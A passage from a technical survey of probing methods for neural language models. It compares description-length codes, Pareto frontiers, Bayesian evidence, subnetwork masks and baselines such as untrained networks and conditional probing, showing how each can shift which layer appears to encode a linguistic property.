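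Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, argue that comparing representations with a single probe can be misleading. They measure the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability a probe assigns to the observed labels, averaged over the prior on its weights. The negative logarithm of the evidence is a codelength, and the variational code is always at least as long. For each representation, they choose the probe with the highest evidence from among linear probes and MLPs with one or two hidden layers.

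The best probe varied with the task and the representation. In tests on single words and grammatical relations in six languages, trained representations usually did best with an MLP. Random vectors did best with a linear probe, which could only learn the most common label from them. For two tasks about whole sentences, a linear probe was best for every representation.

The same reasoning applies to layers. Telling Bob which of ten probe settings Alice has chosen takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which is trivial next to a code of 85 kbits. Description length therefore allows a search over settings on each layer, as long as the code includes the bits that announce the choice, and gives no reason to use the same setting on every layer.

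The method of estimating the codelength can also matter a great deal. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, Blier and Ollivier's best variational code took 89.0 kbits and their best online code 45.3, compared with 166 for the uniform code. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the variational code took 22.2 kbits and the online code 4.10. Voita and Titov suggest that the particular variational method may explain the gap, since on ELMo the two codes for the real tags differ by only about a tenth. A variational code is too long whenever β is a poor match for the ideal distribution of weights, and the mismatch may be worse on some layers than on others.

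The online code avoids the choice of prior, but its length depends on how the probe is trained, including the optimiser, the stopping rule and the block sizes. These choices vary between papers. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) first train a two-layer MLP on 10 percent of their data, then update it ten examples at a time, and average the result over ten random orderings. If a first block that large were used for ELMo and sent with the uniform code, it would take up about 510 kbits on every layer, so compression could never exceed 10. Layer 1 would still have higher compression than layer 2, but the curve would look nearly flat.

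### How the amount of data changes the ranking

Codelength also depends on how many labels Alice sends, and this can reverse the order of the layers. Whitney and colleagues computed online codelengths for part-of-speech tagging on ELMo with a small and a large dataset:

| Number of labelled examples | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 461 | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| 474,838 | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |

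The word layer (layer 0) has the shortest code with 461 examples but by far the longest with 474,838. On the small dataset, the final loss was slightly lower on layer 1 than on layer 0, but codelength also includes the earlier losses, from when the probe had seen even fewer examples and did better on layer 0.

The online codelength is roughly the area under a curve that plots the probe's loss against the number of training examples. With few examples, most of this area comes from the early part of the curve, so the ranking of layers depends on how quickly the probe learns. As the dataset grows, the early part makes up a shrinking share of the area, and the codelength per label approaches the probe's final loss. For very large datasets, ranking layers by codelength is the same as ranking them by ordinary cross-entropy, and the effort that the method is meant to capture has little effect on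 the result.

Compression, which is measured relative to the uniform code, still depends on dataset size. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), which measures how well models of word formation encode the features of speech sounds, uses compression to compare languages with datasets of different sizes. This removes the effect of having more labels to send, but the probe also learns more from a larger dataset. For ELMo's layer 1, Whitney and colleagues' figures give a description length of 2.19 per label with the small dataset and 0.11 with the large one, so the layer's compression rises about twentyfold.

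Whitney and colleagues propose to fix a target loss ε in advance and count only the loss above it:

surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε)

L(i) is the expected loss after training on i examples, and the sum runs over an unlimited supply of examples. Once the probe reaches the target, further examples add nothing unless its loss rises back above it. If the data run out first, the method gives only a lower bound. A set of 461 examples was too small to score any layer with ε set to 0.1. With the full dataset, the surplus was 2,765 for layer 1 and 7,070 for layer 2. The surplus for the word layer was more than 40,882, because its probe never reached the target.

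This makes layer 1's advantage over layer 2 look much bigger than it does in the total codelength, where layer 2 is only 24 percent behind. The result no longer depends on the size of the dataset, but it does depend on ε. Whitney and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures, like the ones they criticise, depend on the probe's form and how it is trained.

### Codelength curves for transformers

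Most published curves of this kind show compression rather than codelength. Compression rises as codelength falls, so the same layer is best on both measures, but the steepest change can come at different places. Suppose the uniform code takes 800 kbits and four successive layers take 400, 200, 100 and 80. Codelength falls most between the first and second layers. Compression goes from 2 to 4, 8 and 10, so it rises most between the second and third layers.

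In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) used the online code to compare the 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. XLNet learns to predict the words of a sentence in shuffled order, and ELECTRA learns to detect words that another network has replaced. On five tasks, from grammatical relations to coreference, compression was generally low in the first layers, higher in the middle and lower again towards the end. Compared with BERT, compression was concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet and in deeper layers in ELECTRA.

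Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training objectives explain the difference. BERT and XLNet have to recover particular words at the top of the network, which may push out other information, whereas spotting a replaced word requires attention to context. The three models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the objective. Fayyaz and colleagues prefer description length to an older method that trains one probe on a weighted mixture of all layers and treats the weights as a measure of each layer's importance. In XLNet, the embeddings are much smaller than the vectors of later layers, and a probe may give them a large weight just to compensate for their size.

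Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, probed for gender in BERT, RoBERTa and JINA (a model used for document search), using 396,347 short biographies. At each layer, they compared the trained model with a copy that had random weights. The trained model's compression fell through most of the network, dropped below the random copy's near the top, and then rose to its highest value at the final layer. They interpret this as the model first abstracting away from gender and later bringing it back.

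The random copy's lead makes the first phase harder to interpret. An untrained network has learned nothing about gender, but its vectors may preserve words such as "she" and "his" well enough for a probe to find them. The fall in the trained model could then mean that individual words become harder to recognise, as they do in other transformers, without any specific suppression of gender. A control property that also depends on a few telltale words but is unrelated to gender would help to distinguish these explanations.

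Papers also differ on whether a higher ratio is better, so each paper's definition needs checking. Voita and Titov divide the uniform codelength by the actual one, so higher is better. Blier and Ollivier divide the actual codelength by the uniform one, so lower is better. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's formula follows Blier and Ollivier, but they interpret higher values as more information about gender, which fits Voita and Titov's definition. Under the formula as written, gender would be hardest to extract at the final layer, where the values peak.

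All of these transformers are encoders. Codelength curves for today's large left-to-right models seem to be rare or nonexistent, so it is unclear whether they would place the boundaries at different layers than accuracy curves do.

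## Comparing layers across a range of probe sizes

Codelength combines a probe's accuracy and complexity into one number. Another option is to keep the two separate, training many probes of different complexity on each layer and comparing all the results. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue for this in *Pareto Probing* because neither quantity is worth optimising alone. The most accurate possible probe measures how much information the sentence contains about the label, regardless of the network. The simplest probes favour the representation that makes each word's identity most obvious.

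### Frontiers that cross

A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto-optimal probes for a representation make up its Pareto frontier, which gives the best accuracy at each level of complexity.

Suppose an experimenter trains probes of several sizes on layers 4 and 8 of a network. A complexity of 0 means the probe ignores the vectors and always guesses the most common label.

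| Complexity of the probe | Accuracy, layer 4 | Accuracy, layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 60% | 80% |
| 20 | 75% | 85% |
| 30 | 72% | 84% |
| 50 | 92% | 86% |

The probes with a complexity of 30 aren't Pareto optimal, because those with a complexity of 20 are simpler and do better. The other probes form the two frontiers, which cross because layer 8 is better for small probes and layer 4 for large ones. This could happen if layer 4 holds detailed information that takes many parameters to decode, while layer 8 holds a cruder summary that is easy to decode.

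The best layer therefore depends on the probe's complexity. With a complexity of 10, accuracy rises by 20 points from layer 4 to layer 8, and a researcher might place a boundary between the two layers. With a complexity of 50, accuracy falls by 6 points between the same layers.

To score a whole frontier, Pimentel and colleagues use the Pareto hypervolume, which here is the area under the frontier. Dividing by the maximum complexity C puts it on the same scale as accuracy:

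hypervolume = (1/C) ∫₀^C a(c) dc

where a(c) is the best accuracy of any probe with complexity c or less. If C is 100, layer 4 scores

(10 × 0.50 + 10 × 0.60 + 30 × 0.75 + 50 × 0.92) / 100 = 0.795

and layer 8 scores 0.815. The calculation needs a maximum because a frontier continues to the right at its highest accuracy, so without a limit the area would be infinite.

But the choice of the maximum, C, can decide which layer comes out ahead. If C is 200, layer 4 leads 0.858 to 0.838, because the large probes now count for more. Switching to a logarithmic scale from 1 to 200 puts layer 8 ahead again, 0.69 to 0.67. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting the hypervolume without the curves, because doing so again reduces the analysis to a single number.

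### Measuring a probe's complexity

*Pareto Probing* uses two measures of complexity for linear probes. The rank of the weight matrix W is the number of independent directions in the vector that the probe can use, which Hewitt and Liang had also restricted. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors in different directions. Training minimises

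loss + λ Σ σᵢ(W)

where σᵢ(W) are the singular values, and a larger λ forces the probe to be simpler.

By these measures, a probe is simple if it uses few directions or has small weights. The nuclear norm also depends on the length of a layer's vectors. If one layer's vectors are twice as long as another's but otherwise identical, its probe can make the same predictions with half the norm. A fair comparison of layers would therefore have to rescale the vectors first.

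For MLP probes, Pimentel and colleagues measure complexity by how well a probe can memorise, so a probe that memorises less counts as simpler. They shuffle the labels among tokens, train the probe on the shuffled labels and record its accuracy on the training set. In a second version they also shuffle the words, which removes structure that might help the probe memorise.

This measure depends on the layer as well as on the probe. At layer 0, all tokens of "the" have the same vector, so no probe can memorise different labels for them. In later layers, context makes the vectors differ, so the same MLP can memorise more and counts as more complex. Two points from different layers may therefore have the same complexity but represent probes of different sizes.

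### BERT and context-free word vectors

Pimentel and colleagues compared representations from different models, not the layers of one model, using data in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish. For each combination of language, representation and task, they trained 100 linear probes and 50 MLPs with up to five hidden layers. One baseline, which they call one-hot, gives each word type its own vector.

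With the simplest linear probes, one-hot vectors did best at part-of-speech tagging in every language. The comparison favors them, because training adjusts these vectors along with the probe, and the nuclear norm measures only the probe's matrix. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot or fastText vectors beat BERT at every nuclear norm. In Finnish, for example, fastText's hypervolume was 0.90 and BERT's was 0.86.

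Pimentel and colleagues argue that part-of-speech tagging leaves little for context to add, because a lookup table that gives each word its most common tag from the training data is already right 86 percent of the time in English. They recommend dependency parsing (finding each word's parent) instead. When they measured complexity by memorisation, BERT had a parsing hypervolume of 0.57 in English and fastText had 0.40. The gap was similar in Finnish, but in Marathi fastText was slightly ahead, by 0.27 to 0.25.

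Probe size also mattered more for some tasks than for others. On tagging, MLPs that memorised poorly were about as accurate as those that memorised well, but on parsing, simpler probes were clearly less accurate. A single probe size may therefore be enough for an easy property but misleading for a harder one.

### A table of layers and probe sizes

The same idea applies to the layers of one model. In a table with a row for each layer and a column for each probe size, each column is a probing curve. A boundary between layers stays the same across probe sizes if it falls between the same two rows in every column. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) presents a table of this kind for a transformer trained on Othello moves. Probes with more hidden units recover the board state more accurately, and accuracy peaks around the middle layers.

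Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, provide such tables for newer language models. They generated pairs of short texts in which a concept such as democracy or envy is present in one and absent from the other, then trained linear probes to tell them apart. To make a probe smaller, they used principal component analysis, which keeps only the directions in which the vectors vary most. A probe with 20 parameters sees 20 of these directions. Their aim was to check that the probes weren't learning the concepts themselves, but the results also show what happens to boundaries. These are the accuracies for Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers:

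| Concept and layer | 20 parameters | 40 | 80 | 4,096 (full size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, layer 1 | 71% | 80% | 88% | 79% |
| Democracy, layer 15 | 72% | 74% | 80% | 96% |
| Democracy, layer 32 | 86% | 89% | 92% | 95% |
| Envy, layer 1 | 70% | 72% | 76% | 84% |
| Envy, layer 15 | 74% | 82% | 87% | 95% |
| Envy, layer 32 | 76% | 81% | 87% | 94% |

For democracy, the boundary depends on the probe's size. With the full-size probe, accuracy rises by 17 points from layer 1 to layer 15 and then levels off. With 80 parameters, it falls by 8 points over the same layers and then rises by 12, which puts the boundary in the second half of the network. For envy, the main rise comes before layer 15 in every column, although it is small with 20 parameters. Three layers are too few to locate either boundary more precisely.

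Part of the full-size probe's boundary for democracy comes from poor training. On layer 1, this probe is 9 points less accurate than the 80-parameter probe, probably because of overfitting, even though it could in principle compute the same function. The frontier uses the better of the two results, so the rise in accuracy from layer 1 to layer 15 shrinks from 17 points to 8.

Any linear probe for a yes-or-no label computes one weighted sum, however many inputs it has. The probes with fewer parameters in this table are "simple" in the sense that they rely on directions with high variance. Layer 15 may therefore encode democracy as linearly as layer 32 does, but in directions where the vectors vary less.

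In other experiments, probe size hardly mattered. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) trained probes to detect false statements in 13 models with a million labels each. Replacing a linear probe with an MLP of 16, 64 or 256 hidden units changed the average score by at most 0.004, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

They also report that probes of rank 4, 16 and 64 almost always matched the linear probe. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because applying two linear maps in a row to produce a single score amounts to one weighted sum, so all of these probes can compute exactly the same functions as the linear probe.

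Wu and Wei compared the MLPs with linear probes on the same layer. *Refit the Probe* did the same and found that an MLP closed at most 0.75 points of the linear probe's shortfall at key layers. Such results show that a linear probe misses little at those layers. But an MLP might still read the property from an earlier layer where a linear probe can't, which would move the boundary earlier. Testing this requires a sweep of probe sizes on the layers just before the boundary.

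A sweep over probe sizes also has to separate the information a larger probe finds in the representations from what the probe itself learns in training. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) trains MLP probes of several widths on vectors from models that control robots, to predict how much of a task remains. As a control, it trains probes of the same widths on shuffled labels. Extra width counts as revealing more information only if it helps significantly more on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

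### Finding a subnetwork

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, probe a network by learning a mask that sets some of its weights to zero, so that the remaining subnetwork performs the task. The remaining weights keep their trained values. Along with the mask, they train a small output classifier that turns the final vectors into labels.

A mask of zeros and ones has no gradient to train on, so during training each mask value is a random number between 0 and 1 that can also land exactly on either end. Training adjusts the odds to minimise

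loss of the masked network + λ × expected share of weights kept

Cao and colleagues compared this method with an MLP probe on 12-layer BERT and on two copies with random weights, one of which kept BERT's trained embeddings. They scored tagging by accuracy, parsing by the share of words assigned the correct parent and relation, and named entity recognition by F1.

| Task and probe | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained embeddings | All weights random |
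|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Tagging, MLP | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Parsing, subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Parsing, MLP | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Named entities, subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Named entities, MLP | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

The subnetwork probe does better than the MLP probe on trained BERT in all three tasks. Cao and colleagues also describe it as less able to learn a task on its own, but on random networks it scores lower than the MLP in only three of the six comparisons, and by a wide margin in only one.

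They measure complexity as the number of bits needed to send the probe, with one bit for each mask value. When one mask value covers an entire weight matrix, the mask takes 72 bits, and the subnetwork still does well at tagging and parsing. The MLP's accuracy drops sharply at around 20,000 bits. However, the count leaves out the output classifier, which has thousands of weights for tagging, so a linear classifier with no MLP in front of it would count as zero bits. The comparison also puts small MLPs at a disadvantage, because they compress BERT's vectors before the classifier receives them.

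A subnetwork is "simple" here if it takes few bits to specify which parts of the network to keep, however much computation those parts perform. This definition suits the question of what a network has already learned, but it makes a subnetwork a different kind of probe from one that reads a single layer.

The masks also give evidence about depth without a separate probe for each layer. Cao and colleagues used the strongest penalty that kept each score within 10 percent of the score from training all of BERT's weights, then counted the weights left in each layer's attention heads. The weights left for tagging were concentrated in the lowest layers, those for parsing higher, and those for named entities higher still, the same order Tenney and colleagues had found. With random layers, the remaining weights were spread evenly.

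This supports the order of the stages more directly than a probing curve does, because it concerns the weights that compute each property. It is less informative about the exact boundaries between stages. The output classifier reads only the top layer, so a mask may keep weights that carry a property up to that layer as well as those that compute it. Going by the published scores, the penalty for keeping weights also differed between tasks. It was 25 for tagging and parsing but only 5 for named entities, so the named-entity mask had less incentive to drop weights.

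Researchers have continued to use the method, for example in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025). For large language models, though, *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) describes learned masks as earlier work and says researchers now widely use circuit analysis. Circuit analysis often finds the components behind a behaviour by intervening on a network's internal vectors.

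### Choosing a probe by Bayesian evidence

Immer and colleagues choose one probe for each representation rather than comparing entire frontiers. They pick the probe with the highest Bayesian evidence, which is the average probability of the observed labels under the probe's prior. The evidence is low if the probe is too simple for any of its settings to make the observed labels likely, or so flexible that it can produce many different labellings and gives little probability to the observed one. In this framework, a probe is simple if it can produce few labellings under its prior.

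Even a linear probe can be too complex by this standard. With weak weight decay, linear probes on BERT overfitted two German tasks. When Immer and colleagues used the evidence to set a separate penalty strength for each weight, many of the weights in linear tagging probes shrank to zero.

They point out that their method, unlike the Pareto hypervolume, doesn't depend on a choice of complexity metric. But it does depend on the prior and the list of candidate probes, which play a similar role. All of their MLPs had 100 hidden units per layer, so the evidence could not select a wider one.

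The evidence gives a single ranking even when frontiers cross, but as with codelength, the ranking can depend on the number of labels. Suppose the best probe on layer 4 has a complexity penalty of 5,000 bits and leaves 0.3 bits of uncertainty per label, while the best on layer 8 has a penalty of 1,000 bits and leaves 0.5. With 10,000 labels, layer 8 is better, with a total of 6,000 bits against 8,000 for layer 4. With 50,000 labels, layer 4 is better, with 20,000 bits against 26,000. This example treats each probe's penalty as fixed, though in practice it would usually grow somewhat with the number of labels.

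Neither Bayesian evidence nor the Pareto hypervolume seems to be widely used to compare the layers of large language models. Recent work mostly varies the width of an MLP probe or the number of inputs to a linear probe, often on only a few layers.

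## Measuring what a layer adds to a baseline

A probe of any size can score well on a layer by reading information that was already in the input. On the Penn Treebank, a lookup table that gives each word its most common part-of-speech tag is right about 90 percent of the time. If a probe scores 97 percent on a middle layer, only the last 7 points require context, and a raw probing curve doesn't separate them from the other 90. Researchers have tried four corrections: comparing the trained network with an untrained one, giving the probe a baseline representation along with the layer, measuring each layer's gain over the layer before it, and placing every score between a floor and a ceiling. Some of these corrections can move the peak of a curve.

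### Untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained two-layer LSTMs (recurrent networks, like ELMo) on translation, language modelling and two other tasks. They compared these with LSTMs whose weights, including the embeddings, stayed random. They trained their probes, MLPs with 1,000 hidden units, on 100, 10 and 1 percent of the labelled sentences.

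The table gives tagging accuracy on layers 0, 1 and 2 for one of the two untrained networks and for a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

| Labelled data | Most common tag for each word | Untrained network | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 90.2, 93.7, 90.5 | 90.6, 96.7, 96.9 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 88.3, 90.5, 85.0 | 90.2, 96.0, 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 79.1, 74.5, 68.7 | 89.7, 94.8, 94.3 |

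When the probe is trained on all the labels, layer 1 of the untrained network is only 3 points behind layer 1 of the trained network. With 1 percent of the labels, it is 20 points behind and does worse than the lookup table. The same thing happens with supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines grammatically with its neighbours. The gap between the best layers of the two networks grows from 7.7 points to 23.

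Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes were memorising which combinations of words go with which tags. A probe with enough labelled examples can do this even on an untrained recurrent network, because the network mixes a word's vector with those of its neighbours without erasing them. To test this, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words from a single vector. The probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one, so the trained networks' higher tagging accuracy can't come from a better record of the neighbouring words.

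Subtracting the untrained network's accuracy layer by layer changes the shape of the curve, because that accuracy also varies by layer. When the probe is trained on all the labels, the language model's two upper layers are within 0.2 points of each other, but its gain over the untrained network is 3.0 points on layer 1 and 6.4 on layer 2. Subtraction can even reverse the order of the layers. In a translation model trained without attention on 5 million sentence pairs, accuracy is 95.8 percent on layer 1 and 92.9 percent on layer 2, but the gain over the untrained network is 2.1 points on layer 1 and 2.4 on layer 2.

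Subtracting the untrained baseline favors layer 2 because a second random layer scrambles the input further, and training prevents some of that damage. Crediting layer 2 for this is fair if the question is what training contributed, but not if it is where tags are easiest to read. The size of the correction also depends on how much labeled data the probe gets. On layer 1, the language model's lead over the untrained model is 3.0 points with all the labels and 20.3 with 1 percent of them. Plotting the trained and untrained curves side by side, at more than one amount of data, avoids having to choose a single question or amount of data.

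The untrained network's curve peaks at layer 1, as do the curves of most of the trained models. Zhang and Bowman conclude that the architecture may make tags easier to read from the lower layer, whatever the network has learned. This weakens the usual interpretation of ELMo's curve, that the lower layer specialises in syntax.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes making the comparison a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people, and found "responses" using the standard analysis of the time. Similarly, the paper reports that a probe can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance from the vectors of a BERT with random weights. The proposed test randomises the network many times and checks whether the trained network's score stands out from the randomised networks' scores. The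 paper also suggests randomising a single block of layers, which comes closer to measuring what those layers contribute.

### Giving the probe the baseline as well

A simpler baseline is the network's own layer 0. Baselined probing, as Hewitt and colleagues call it, scores layer 0 and a later layer separately, then subtracts the first score from the second. This penalises the later layer for losing information that was in layer 0, even if it has added something new.

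Suppose a label consists of two independent bits, one that depends on the word and one that depends on its context. Layer 0 holds only the word bit, layer 3 holds both, and layer 9 holds only the context bit. Probed separately, the layers score 1, 2 and 1 bits, so subtracting layer 0's score leaves 1 bit for layer 3 and none for layer 9. But both layers add the context bit to what layer 0 holds. Layer 9 scores zero only because it has lost the word bit, which is still available from layer 0.

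Conditional probing corrects this by giving the probe layer 0 every time. The experimenter trains one probe on the baseline B alone and another on B joined end to end with the layer's vector H. The difference in their losses is

I_V(H → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, H)

which is the usable information that H adds to B. In the example, it is 1 bit for both layer 3 and layer 9. The conditional score exceeds the baselined one by

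H_V(Y | H) − H_V(Y | B, H)

which is how much the baseline still helps a probe that already has the layer. This measures what the layer has dropped or made harder to read.

Hewitt and colleagues used linear probes on ELMo to predict 17 coarse part-of-speech tags. Baselined probing gives 0.20 bits for layer 1 and 0.16 for layer 2, and conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. So about half of layer 1's lead came from information already in layer 0, though this estimate is rough because the figures are rounded to two decimals. Selectivity put layer 2 ahead, but layer 1 has a small lead when the probe also receives the word's embedding with each layer.

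The effect is clearer in RoBERTa, which has twelve layers above the embedding. These figures are in bits and are calculated from the losses the paper lists for each layer.

| Property and method | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 8 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, baselined | 0.191 | 0.219 | 0.207 | 0.175 |
| Part of speech, conditional | 0.194 | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.219 |
| Grammatical relation, baselined | 0.641 | 0.841 | 0.835 | 0.722 |
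| Grammatical relation, conditional | 0.703 | 0.873 | 0.868 | 0.784 |
| Sentiment, baselined | −0.002 | 0.098 | 0.176 | 0.060 |
| Sentiment, conditional | 0.006 | 0.090 | 0.177 | 0.076 |

For part of speech, the baselined curve peaks at layer 4 and then falls by a fifth, while the conditional curve is nearly flat from layer 3 to layer 11. The conditional curve is highest at layer 8, but only by 0.001 bits, so the missing decline matters more than the new peak. The baselined curve's decline after layer 4 therefore reflects the loss of word identity rather than the end of a part-of-speech stage. The curves for the other two properties change much less. Grammatical relations peak at layer 4 and sentiment at layer 7 with both methods.

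Differences of a few thousandths of a bit are within the noise. In theory, extra input can't make the best probe worse, but adding the embedding to layer 4 raised the sentiment probe's loss from 0.545 to 0.549.

Conditional probing results also depend on the probe. In the two-layer XOR network from earlier, layer 1 adds a full bit to layer 0 for a linear probe and nothing for an MLP. Similarly, RoBERTa's upper layers add only what a linear probe can't read from the embedding, which could include facts about the word itself that later layers have merely made easier for the probe to read. And a flat conditional curve, like any plateau, doesn't show that the upper layers compute anything further about the property.

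### Gain over the previous layer

Both of those methods compare every layer with layer 0, whereas Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, compare each layer with the one just below it. They argue that the tagger's place in a traditional language-processing system is where it adds the tags, no matter how long later components pass them along. Their four basic metrics use accuracy, where Acc(i, j) is the accuracy of a probe that gets layers i and j together.

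| Baseline | Separate scores | Joint probe |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 ("global") | GBP = Acc(i) − Acc(0) | GCP = Acc(i, 0) − Acc(0) |
| Previous layer ("local") | LBP = Acc(i) − Acc(i−1) | LCP = Acc(i, i−1) − Acc(i−1) |

A fifth metric, emergent information, turns the local conditional gains into shares of the total:

EMIᵢ = max(0, LCPᵢ) / Σ max(0, LCPₖ)

Kunz and Kuhlmann chose two pairs of tasks in which one task should plausibly come later in the network than the other. In the first pair, the probe predicts part-of-speech tags, and they score it separately on words with their most common tag and words with a less common one, which should need more context. In the second, the probe predicts either a word's grammatical parent or its grandparent. They trained MLP probes with 64 hidden units on seven 12-layer BERT models, each for a different language. The table shows averages over the seven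 models.

| Task | Peak layer, GBP | Peak layer, GCP | Peak layer, LBP | Peak layer, LCP | EMI share of layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common tag | 3.6 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Less common tag | 6.1 | 7.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 77% |
| Parent | 6.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 67% |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 7.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 61% |

Accuracy peaks around the middle of the network, but most of the gain comes in the first three layers, which would contribute only 25 percent if every layer gained equally. EMI counts negative gains as zero, so random fluctuations in the later layers can only raise those layers' total. The true share of the first three layers may therefore be even higher.

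The expected order of the tasks mostly disappears. Less common tags have their largest gain earlier than common ones. Grandparents come slightly later than parents by EMI share, but not by the layer with the largest gain. In five of the seven models, the conditional curve falls more steeply for less common tags than for common ones, which casts doubt on the explanation that conditional probing peaks late because deep layers specialise in words with unusual tags.

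Individual models differ a great deal. Layers 1 to 3 supply 79 percent of the gain for parents in the Czech model and 27 percent in the Hebrew one. Kunz and Kuhlmann leave open whether differences between the languages explain this, because they compared only seven models, and the models also differ in their training data.

LBP is the slope of the accuracy curve, and adding up the slopes gives the curve back. It therefore contains no new information, as Kunz and Kuhlmann more or less accept, but it draws attention to the steepest rise instead of the highest point. LCP does add something, because it leaves out what the new layer has dropped, but it can count the same information twice if one layer loses it and the next recovers it. In practice, the two measures gave almost the same results.

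Random weights can produce some of the gain at layer 1, as they did in ELMo, so a large gain there doesn't mean that the network has learned grammar at that layer. In Zhang and Bowman's LSTMs, tagging accuracy rises by 3.5 points from layer 0 to layer 1 in the untrained network, compared with 6.1 in the trained one. We can't assume the same proportion for BERT, but probing an untrained BERT would show how much of its early gain requires training.

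Tenney and colleagues' cumulative scoring of BERT also credits a layer only with what it adds to the layers below. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) isolates a layer's contribution more directly, by probing the difference between the vectors after and before the layer:

Δₗ = hₗ₊₁ − hₗ

Probing the layer's update, Δₗ, removes most of what was already in the residual stream, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the layer added the property. To erase something from the stream, a layer has to write its negative, which a linear probe can decode just as easily. A peak in this curve could mark the layer that deletes the property.

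### Floors, ceilings and headroom

The baselines so far come from a network's vectors. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, takes the baseline from the input text. The floor is the best R² that a predictor can reach from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best it can reach from the full input. The distance between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

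U = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means the probe does no better than the simple inputs, and 1 means it recovers everything the full input could reveal.

Garg applied this to linear probes that Gurnee and Tegmark had trained on Llama-2 to predict the coordinates of places from their names. To set the floor, Garg trained ordinary regressors, without a language model, on counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name. The ceiling is hard to estimate because locating a city takes knowledge that the probe's training data doesn't contain. Garg therefore set it to 1, which can only lower a positive U. A better text-only predictor would raise the floor, so the values are approximate.

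| Places or dates | Floor | Probe R², 7B and 70B models | U, 7B and 70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88, 0.91 | 0.70, 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80, 0.86 | 0.63, 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22, 0.36 | −0.17, 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79, 0.83 | 0.46, 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79, 0.89 | 0.75, 0.86 |

Spelling alone accounts for more than half of the raw score for world and US places, but the probes still recover most of the headroom. In New York City, where names often include a borough or a street number, the probes do no better than spelling alone. For the smaller model, the probes for the dates of historical figures and of works of entertainment both have a raw R² of 0.79, but the first recovers 46 percent of the headroom and the second 75 percent.

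The method works badly when the baseline is already close to perfect accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's vectors, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg found that a classifier using only the words and character sequences in the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98, and every probe's accuracy fell within the classifier's margin of error. With so little room for improvement, a probe's lead of two points on gender gives a U of 0.27, and a shortfall of one point on education gives −0.24, so it is better to compare the raw scores. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written the conversations, playing users whose attributes were meant to show in the text. The result therefore leaves open whether Llama-2-Chat represents its users, but it removes most of the evidence that the probes seemed to provide.

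A ceiling is most useful for comparing curves from different datasets. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies and probed them for the studies' total precision. On a new kind of data, the share of the headroom recovered stayed at 0.95. The conditional gain over the simple inputs fell from 0.58 to 0.31 because the new data contained less information about the answer, which reduced the headroom from 0.62 to 0.33. Without the ceiling, the drop in gain would have suggested that the representation had become much worse.

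Within one dataset, a baseline taken from the text is the same for every layer, so it can't change which layer scores highest, but it can greatly change which layer first beats the baseline. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) trained probes to identify prompts that derail the responses of a 70-billion-parameter model. From layer 4 onward, these probes beat others trained on shuffled labels. But a probe on a much smaller model, which never gave such responses, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.72 only by detecting how ambiguous the prompts were. The large model's accuracy is 0.74 at layer 20 and levels off at 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36. Using the small model's score as the baseline therefore moves the start of the rise from layer 4 to around layer 20. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) sets a stricter standard in one of its tests, requiring probes to beat a text-only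 classifier by at least 10 points.

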